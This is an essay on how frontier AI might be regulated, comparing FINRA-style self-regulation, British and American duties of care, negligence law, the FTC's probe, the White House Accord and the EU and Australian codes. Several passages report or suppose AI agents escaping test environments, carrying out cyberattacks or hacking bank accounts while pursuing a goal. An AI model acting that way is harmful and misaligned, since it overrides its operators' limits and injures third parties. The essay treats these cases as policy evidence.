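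The plan was partly a response to the government's improvised interventions. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A permanent regulator with published standards would have made such decisions more predictable. But it was unclear who would pay for it, what tests it would use, or what the SEC would do in a field so far from its own.

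Several leading developers liked the general idea. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing before release and a single American system. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, and reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

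By early December, the plan had not produced a regulator, and the administration does not appear to have adopted or formally dropped it. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described it as still under consideration on 3 September. But Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Truthout, *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*). Bessent himself told a House committee that the large developers must not be allowed "regulatory capture" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

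Compulsory membership would need an Act of Congress, and the bills attracting attention there take other approaches. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Anthropic's draft bill relies on outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections. One of them, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers hire licensed auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

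### What an industry body could do better than an agency

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could narrow the gap between what developers know and what their regulator knows. Under Thomas's plan, developers would lend safety staff to the committees that write the Forum's rules. Industry fees would fund the Forum, so it could offer market salaries, which a government agency can't, and it wouldn't depend on Congress for money every year.

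An SRO could also update its rules faster than a legislature. If a new model made an old test useless, the Forum could change the test immediately, and the agency could suspend the change if it objected. FINRA has used this procedure for years, which gives the claim some practical support, although brokers' business changes more slowly than AI.

A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Requiring every developer to do the same tests removes that disadvantage. Each member also gains a reason to report rivals that cheat, and its engineers may notice signs that a government inspector would miss. One developer's disaster could discredit all of them. The same fear led nuclear operators to set up their own peer-review institute, an adviser to the institute argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*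 (2026).

### Capture, antitrust and a very small club

A regulator's members may capture it, so that it serves them instead of the public. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. But members could still write rules that suit their own business model, such as ones that make it very hard to release a model that anyone can download.

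The other source of capture is funding. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations article, July 2026) compares an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public governors a majority on its board, but these governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

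Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have AI companies fund shared testing equipment, and only neutral sources fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would weaken the industry's hold on the standards, but it would give up some of the financial independence from Congress that makes an SRO attractive.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. It restricts agreements between rivals to hold products back, and a minimum testing period could look like such an agreement. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on AI self-regulation, treats antitrust as the central legal limit on private governance. Congress can remove much of the risk by writing the SRO into law, as it did in finance. But rivals who meet to set standards may still exploit their customers. A 1994 scandal revealed that Nasdaq dealers had been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit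 margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board.

FINRA has thousands of members, whereas an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas sees this as an advantage because a frontier developer can't hide the way the fraudster Bernie Madoff could among thousands of brokers. But members of such a small group may go easy on one another, because each knows its own case could be next.

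Having so few developers also makes punishment harder. Few investors notice when FINRA expels four firms in a year, but expelling a leading AI developer could cut off millions of users. Fines on FINRA's scale would have little effect. FINRA imposed only two fines of $5 million or more in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. A $5 million fine would be 1 per cent of $500 million, the yearly AI revenue at which Anthropic's framework would start to cover a developer. Suspending a single model is more promising, because it would cost the developer a lot of money but leave its older models in use.

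The US Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In a case that Alpine Securities brought against FINRA, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute commentary points out that a private body may be unconstitutional if it is loosely supervised, but may be as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on if it is tightly supervised. It recommends creating several small bodies, each under an agency that knows the field, and leaving decisions to block a model to the government. This arrangement would suit biological and cyber risks, but no existing agency specialises in AI systems that escape human control.

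### Does the comparison with finance survive a catastrophe?

FINRA can learn from its failures, as it did when it created a whistleblower office after the Madoff fraud, and cheated customers can often get some money back. Neither would help much after an engineered pandemic. Thomas accepts this, so his version depends on testing models before release.

FINRA also does some checking in advance. In 2024, it reviewed 75,125 advertisements and other sales communications. A reviewer can compare an advertisement with a written rule, but AI has no equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. Evaluators also see only what a developer chooses to show them, unless the law guarantees access.

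A review in the 30 days before release would come too late for some dangers. The Cato Institute commentary mentions recent incidents in which internally used models escaped their test environments. To catch such failures, an SRO would need access throughout development. It would then hold secrets about every leading model, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

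In finance, an SRO, FINRA, polices brokers, but government agencies such as the Federal Reserve supervise the banks whose collapse could bring down the economy. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act follows the banking model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Banking is the better comparison for catastrophic risks, although a government that copied it would need technical staff it now lacks.

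Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes that SROs could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that even a well-designed SRO would be limited because frontier AI has no body of federal law comparable to the securities laws, which Congress has built up over nearly a century and which FINRA enforces alongside its own rules. Unless Congress first set out what developers owe the public, an AI SRO would mostly enforce standards that its own members had helped to write. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the securities laws and the SEC behind it.

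## What would a general legal duty require of a developer?

Legislators could impose a general duty to the public on frontier developers, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Employers in Britain and the United States have had such duties for about fifty years, and negligence law imposes one on almost everyone. These duties differ in who has to prove what, which matters a great deal when the developer holds most of the evidence.

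### The American workplace duty

American employers must follow the detailed standards of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The general duty clause of a 1970 statute also requires them to keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA applies the clause to hazards that its standards don't cover.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), the government must prove four things to establish a breach: that something in the workplace was a hazard to an employee, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm, and that there was a feasible way to remove or materially reduce it.

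The clause can apply to an employer who didn't know about a danger if a reasonably prudent person familiar with the industry would have recognised it. The government can prove a violation even if nobody was hurt, but an accident alone is not proof. If an employer already has safety procedures, the government has to show that they were inadequate. It did so against SeaWorld after a whale attack, and against a psychiatric hospital whose protocols on patient violence were incomplete and inconsistently applied. If a developer owed a similar duty and its staff followed its safety framework only some of the time, it would be in much the same position as the hospital.

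The existing clause protects workers, so an AI version would have to protect the public instead. Developers could hardly deny that biological weapons and cyberattacks are recognised hazards, because their own safety frameworks name them. But the duty might not cover a dangerous ability that nobody in the industry expected. The agency would also have to identify a feasible safeguard that the developer should have used, which requires the kind of technical knowledge that governments lack.

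### Britain's test of gross disproportion

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts more of the burden on the firm. Employers must protect their workers, and anyone else their business puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on this phrase, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

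A precaution can therefore be compulsory in Britain even if it costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, describes this as a bias on the side of safety. It has no formula for how large the disproportion must be, but believes the acceptable multiple should rise with the risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* suggests that a multiple of more than 10 is unlikely.

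The legal basis for this is weaker than one might expect. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and was decided long before the Act. HSE concedes that no authoritative case settles whether the multiple should rise with the risk.

HSE gives its inspectors several instructions that would be useful for regulating AI. They must ignore whether a particular firm can afford a safeguard, so a developer could not use its financial trouble as a reason to omit one. They should not assume that a practice is good because the whole industry follows it. They should also give weight to the number of people who might die at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

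Inspectors mostly compare what a firm does with established good practice and rarely need to do any arithmetic. A firm can't use a cost calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. Explicit calculation is for cases where no good practice exists, which for now would include much of frontier AI.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act also gives prosecutors an unusual advantage by making the accused prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". In 1975 an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution instead. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because a defendant would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable in order to comply (Hansard, *Health and safety breaches proof*). The same reasoning would apply to a developer, which holds the test results and knows which safeguards it rejected.

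### Negligence

American developers already owe a general duty under tort law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never used its products. If its failure to take reasonable care harms someone, that person can sue for compensation.

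In the paper's hypothetical case of careless development, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. In another case, a user asks a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the last, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. The developer could plausibly be liable in all of these cases, but there was hardly any case law on general-purpose models when the paper was written.

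Much would depend on whether a court thought the harm foreseeable. A developer is usually not liable for a criminal's misuse of its model if it could not have foreseen that misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings by experts, and by developers themselves, to make this defence harder. It has become harder still since OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform, because developers can no longer easily claim that an escape from a test is unimaginable. But states may still differ, as they do over whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

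Courts also look at what other firms do. If a developer ignores a safety practice that most of its rivals follow, a court will treat that as strong evidence of negligence. Obeying every applicable regulation helps a developer but does not fully protect it, unless a legislature has granted a safe harbour like the certification one that California considered and dropped.

Negligence law can perversely discourage developers from investigating dangers. If a developer records what it finds, a claimant can later use that record against it, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require developers to investigate, or make an investigation count as evidence that the developer took care.

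### A $20 million safeguard

These duties depend heavily on the numbers a developer puts into them. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard with a one-time cost of $20 million would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $5 million a year.

Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula, from a 1947 American negligence case about a barge, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If only one year is counted, the safeguard costs four times what it saves, and the developer can leave it out. Over four years it breaks even. Over ten years it saves $50 million, and the developer would be negligent to omit it.

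The table divides the cost of the safeguard by its expected benefit, for different probabilities and periods, and ignores discounting.

| Yearly chance of the harm | Expected saving per year | Cost ÷ benefit, 1 year | Cost ÷ benefit, 4 years | Cost ÷ benefit, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
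| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | 400 | 100 | 40 |

Hand's formula requires the developer to install the safeguard if the figure is below 1, and the British test with a multiple of 10 requires it if the figure is 10 or less. The British test is stricter, since it would require the safeguard even for a 1-in-10,000 risk if the period were ten years. But a developer that put the risk at 1 in 100,000 could leave the safeguard out under either test, whichever of these periods it used.

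The right period is debatable. In its chemical plant example, the HSE checklist counts all 25 years of the plant's expected life. A developer may replace a model within a year and could argue that only that year counts. If the safeguard will also protect the model's successors, a regulator could reasonably insist on a longer period.

The probability matters even more. An explosion at HSE's example plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 a year. Preventing it for 25 years is worth about £9,300 at 2003 prices, so even with a multiple of 10 the company need spend no more than about £93,000. Engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion from how often valves and pumps have failed. Nobody has comparable records for a biological attack planned with the help of an AI model, so the estimate would have to come from the developer's own tests and judgement.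 A developer that estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would cut the calculated value of a safeguard by nine-tenths, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove the estimate wrong.

A duty that relies on each firm's own estimate of safety is a problem even when firms are honest. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release their models may be those that judge them safest, even if irrationally. The duty would then restrain the most overconfident firm least.

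HSE partly remedies this by making uncertainty count against the firm. It expects firms to use cautious inputs and to check how the answer changes if those inputs are wrong. If some inputs may be off by a factor of three or more, HSE is not persuaded by a calculation in which a safeguard's cost exceeds the acceptable multiple by less than that factor. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so a regulator that applied HSE's approach would rarely accept a calculation as the only reason for leaving out an affordable safeguard.

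### When should a principle become a rule?

Legislators could avoid these arguments by requiring the safeguard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) compares specific rules like this with broader principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For AI, a principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and a rule might require a particular test for dangerous abilities.

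| | Specific rule | High-level principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out what safe conduct is | Policymakers | The developer |
| Certainty for the developer | Higher | Lower |
| Checking and enforcement | Usually easier and cheaper | Case by case, and often costlier |
| When the technology changes | Often needs updating | Lasts longer |
| Effect on new safety methods | Little reason to invent them | Encourages developers to invent them |
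| Typical failure | Box-ticking and loopholes | Too much or too little compliance, and unclear responsibility |

Requirements in the same law can range from detailed rules to broad duties. Schuett and colleagues would allow a detailed rule only where people understand the risk well and know what conduct reduces it. Governments could already specify what information developers must report, but the science of testing for dangerous abilities is too young to justify prescribing one method. For now, the law should only require adequate testing and describe its purpose.

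They advise starting mainly with principles, watching developers closely, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before each release. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerge and the regulator learns more, rules should replace principles.

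American nuclear regulation began with specific requirements. From the 1990s the regulator turned towards principles, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the regulator started out with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed nuclear technology first, whereas most AI expertise is in the companies.

Schuett and colleagues base the recommendation on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers are rich enough to cope with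 legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

The assumption about regulators' judgement is the most doubtful. In the invented example, a regulator that couldn't tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk couldn't tell whether the developer had complied. Assessing a plan is usually easier than writing one, and officials can ask independent experts for help, but the proposal still needs close oversight to work. A government that adopted the principles without hiring staff to oversee developers would get something close to self-regulation, at least until a disaster led to a court case.

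### California and New York tried to write a duty for AI

California came close to imposing such a duty with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered very large and expensive models, and dealt with "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An early version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. In August 2024, Wiener replaced this unfamiliar standard with "reasonable care", which courts use in negligence cases.

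Under the final text, courts would also have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The state's Attorney General could have sued without waiting for a victim to sue, although civil penalties would have been largely limited to breaches that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

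Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope. It covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. His objection did not concern the duty of reasonable care, which developers already owed in negligence.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban alongside its duty of care. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would have met the duty of care, but under the ban it would still have had to withhold a model that remained too dangerous.

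Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. The amended law replaces the prohibition with transparency and reporting duties much like those in a 2025 Californian law, so neither state's frontier AI law contains a general duty to keep models reasonably safe. A developer in New York must tell the state about its safety practices, but if these are weak, an injured person will still have to rely on ordinary tort law.

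### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

Federal law already contains a general prohibition that can apply to AI companies, although Congress did not write it with AI in mind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in almost any industry. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

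The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their AI agents had escaped from tests and carried out cyberattacks. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the agency sent both companies subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

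The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. One of its main concerns is whether the companies took reasonable precautions to protect users from unpredictable behaviour. It has similarly used its powers before against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

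The probe shows one way for the state to learn more of what a developer knows, because the companies must hand over internal records that they would not volunteer. The prohibition on deception may also matter, because if a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, the FTC could argue that the developer misled its customers.

But the investigation began only after the incidents, and its legal consequences are uncertain. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). For a first breach, the agency usually obtains an order about the company's future conduct, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Its powers also concern consumers, so they suit a chatbot that endangers its users much better than a model that helps a terrorist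 attack people who don't use it.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their own states' consumer protection laws in the same week as the FTC's subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### Can anyone enforce a duty this vague?

A developer that must take "reasonable" precautions may not know what they are until a court rules, perhaps years after the model's release. A vague requirement can also be hard for a regulator to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing.

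Britain reduces the uncertainty with approved codes of practice. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, departing from a code is not in itself an offence. But if a prosecutor proves that a firm departed from a relevant part of the code, the court will treat the breach of duty as proved unless it is satisfied that the firm complied in some other way. A developer could follow such a code and be fairly confident of its legal position, or use a method it thought better and be ready to show that the method met the duty. This is probably the best answer to the complaint about vagueness, though a good code will be hard to write for the dangers people understand least.

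Hindsight is a separate problem, because after a catastrophe a judge or jury may find it obvious that the developer should have spent the $20 million, even if the risk had honestly looked like 1 in 100,000. Developers could protect themselves by recording their estimates and reasons before each release, and a regulator could review them before anyone knows the outcome. Safety cases would serve this purpose. But without some legal credit for candour, developers would still have an incentive to write down as little as possible.

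The duty may also require no more than the industry already does. There are so few frontier developers that three or four companies could set the custom by which courts judge them all, and a company slightly more careful than its careless rivals would look responsible. SB 1047 would have included that comparison as one factor among several. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that many of the leading researchers who might testify as experts have close ties to the developers. HSE rightly refuses to treat a practice as good just because it is universal, but a regulator can apply that principle only if it knows of a better practice that the whole industry has missed.

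The most serious difficulty with a negligence claim is proving what caused the harm. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that courts are poorly equipped to handle election interference, which causes no clear injury to a person or property.

A duty that a public agency enforces avoids much of this, because it can apply to the risk itself. British courts have held that "risk" in part of the 1974 Act means the possibility of danger, so an inspector can act before anyone is hurt. OSHA doesn't have to wait for an accident either. Section 40 then puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to explain why it could not have done more. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had exposed people to a risk, and the court would need enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation.

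Legislators would also have to specify which harms the duty covers. The workplace duties protect life and health, and SB 1047 and the RAISE bill dealt with mass casualties and very large losses. People broadly agree that these outcomes are bad and can tell when they have happened. A duty not to damage public trust in elections would be much harder to enforce, because such damage is difficult to establish.

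## What is gained when governments negotiate terms with developers?

A legislature can impose a general duty on developers that object to it, but a negotiated agreement needs their signatures, so the government has to offer them something or threaten them with something worse. Agreements differ most in how strong a backstop the government has if a developer refuses to sign or breaks the agreement. The main American agreement with frontier developers has almost no backstop, while European and Australian regulators can fall back on statutes.

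### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

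The Accord's terms fit on one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of them. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
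3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model in training starts probing another company's network. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed. The controls should detect the probing, and the internal team should make sure someone closes the hole. The auditor should test whether the controls would catch a second attempt, and the board committee should hear about all of it. But the four layers don't oblige a company to tell the government or the owner of the network, or to stop the training.

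Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company therefore chooses and pays its own auditor, which does not need the government licence that Hadfield and Clark or Ball would require. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the usual faults of government licensing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

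On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set some dates. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. Reuters reported these milestones from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

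The dates make the Accord easier to check. An outsider can't readily judge whether Meta's controls are "robust", but can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors are due to start a month before the companies need to have minimum standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company may be able to set its own minimum. None of the milestones requires anyone to publish what an auditor finds.

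The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks these public promises, presumably by treating the breach as deception. The dates would help, since a missing auditor is much easier to prove than a weak control. But the administration would have to accuse its own partners. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That role may not deter him, since the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about two weeks after they signed.

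Legislation is the other possible backstop. The signatories acknowledged that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That is a weak threat from a president who has dismissed calls for guardrails. Congress is a more credible source of pressure because the FRONTIER Act contains many of the same elements as the Accord, but Trump could veto the Act.

### A review framework that the public can't read

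The Accord followed another voluntary arrangement, which Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order concerns models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of this ability and to design a framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

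Under the order's wording, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get a model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore see the model considerably earlier than the public does. News reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, usually say only that the 30 days come before release or before public release.

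Industry had some success before anyone signed up. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that this draft proposed a 90-day review. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the final order for what it still allowed companies to release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

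The order expressly rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence. But it leaves the government's other legal powers alone, and in the same month export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. A developer that refused a review might reasonably worry that the government would use those powers against it. This gives the framework a kind of backstop, but a poor one because nobody has told developers what would trigger it or how to avoid it.

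The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The criteria for covered models would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

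Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish how long a review lasts, who may take part and what happens if they find a serious danger. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer may therefore have to plan a release around rules that only its largest rivals have read.

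### Europe's code of practice

The European Union already had a law when it negotiated with developers. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and lets the European Commission fine them for breaches. Many of these duties are broad. For example, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes in detail one way to do so.

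Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting under the Commission's AI Office. Developers did not write the text, but they argued over it. They were among nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, who could comment on the drafts as they appeared.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, including the frontier developers. A signatory must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The framework must define risk levels, mainly by what a model can do, and explain what would make the remaining risk acceptable.

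Before releasing a model, the signatory must always assess four risks, and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable by the framework's criteria, the signatory must add safeguards or hold the model back. It then sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

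Signatories also have two days to report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Accord sets no such deadlines for an American developer that hires an auditor under it.

This comes close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and the state enforces them. The main difference is that the AI Office doesn't have to approve a framework before the company uses it. A developer can therefore choose lenient criteria for acceptable risk and release a model before officials have objected.

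A signatory can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act's duties, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company is following the code. The Commission may also count the company's commitments as a reason to lower a fine. These benefits are modest compared with the immunity that California considered, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among about two dozen companies on the Commission's first list of full signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

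Meta is still bound by the Act despite its refusal to sign, and xAI must still meet the duties on transparency and copyright. A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the experts did not finish an adequate code in time.

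How well this works is still hard to judge. The Commission gained its power to enforce these duties only in August 2026.

### Australia's power to reject a code

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has a more direct threat, because she can write a binding standard if an industry's draft code doesn't give the community appropriate safeguards. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft these codes, which set out how online services should handle illegal and harmful material. If a code's safeguards are appropriate, she registers it, and it then covers every company in that part of the industry, including those that didn't help draft it.

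The associations submitted eight codes on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. In June 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, accepted five of them. She rejected the codes for messaging services and for a broad group of websites, apps and file storage because their commitments to detect and remove known child abuse material were too weak. She put off deciding on the search engine code because search companies had begun adding generative AI to their products after drafting it. The industry rewrote that code to cover AI-generated abuse material, and she registered it in September.

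Her standards for the two rejected areas took effect on 22 December 2024 and cover some generative AI services and some platforms that distribute AI models. In September 2025 the commissioner issued a warning under one of the standards to a British company that ran "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and people had used them to make such images of schoolchildren. The company faced a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, and in November it blocked Australian users.

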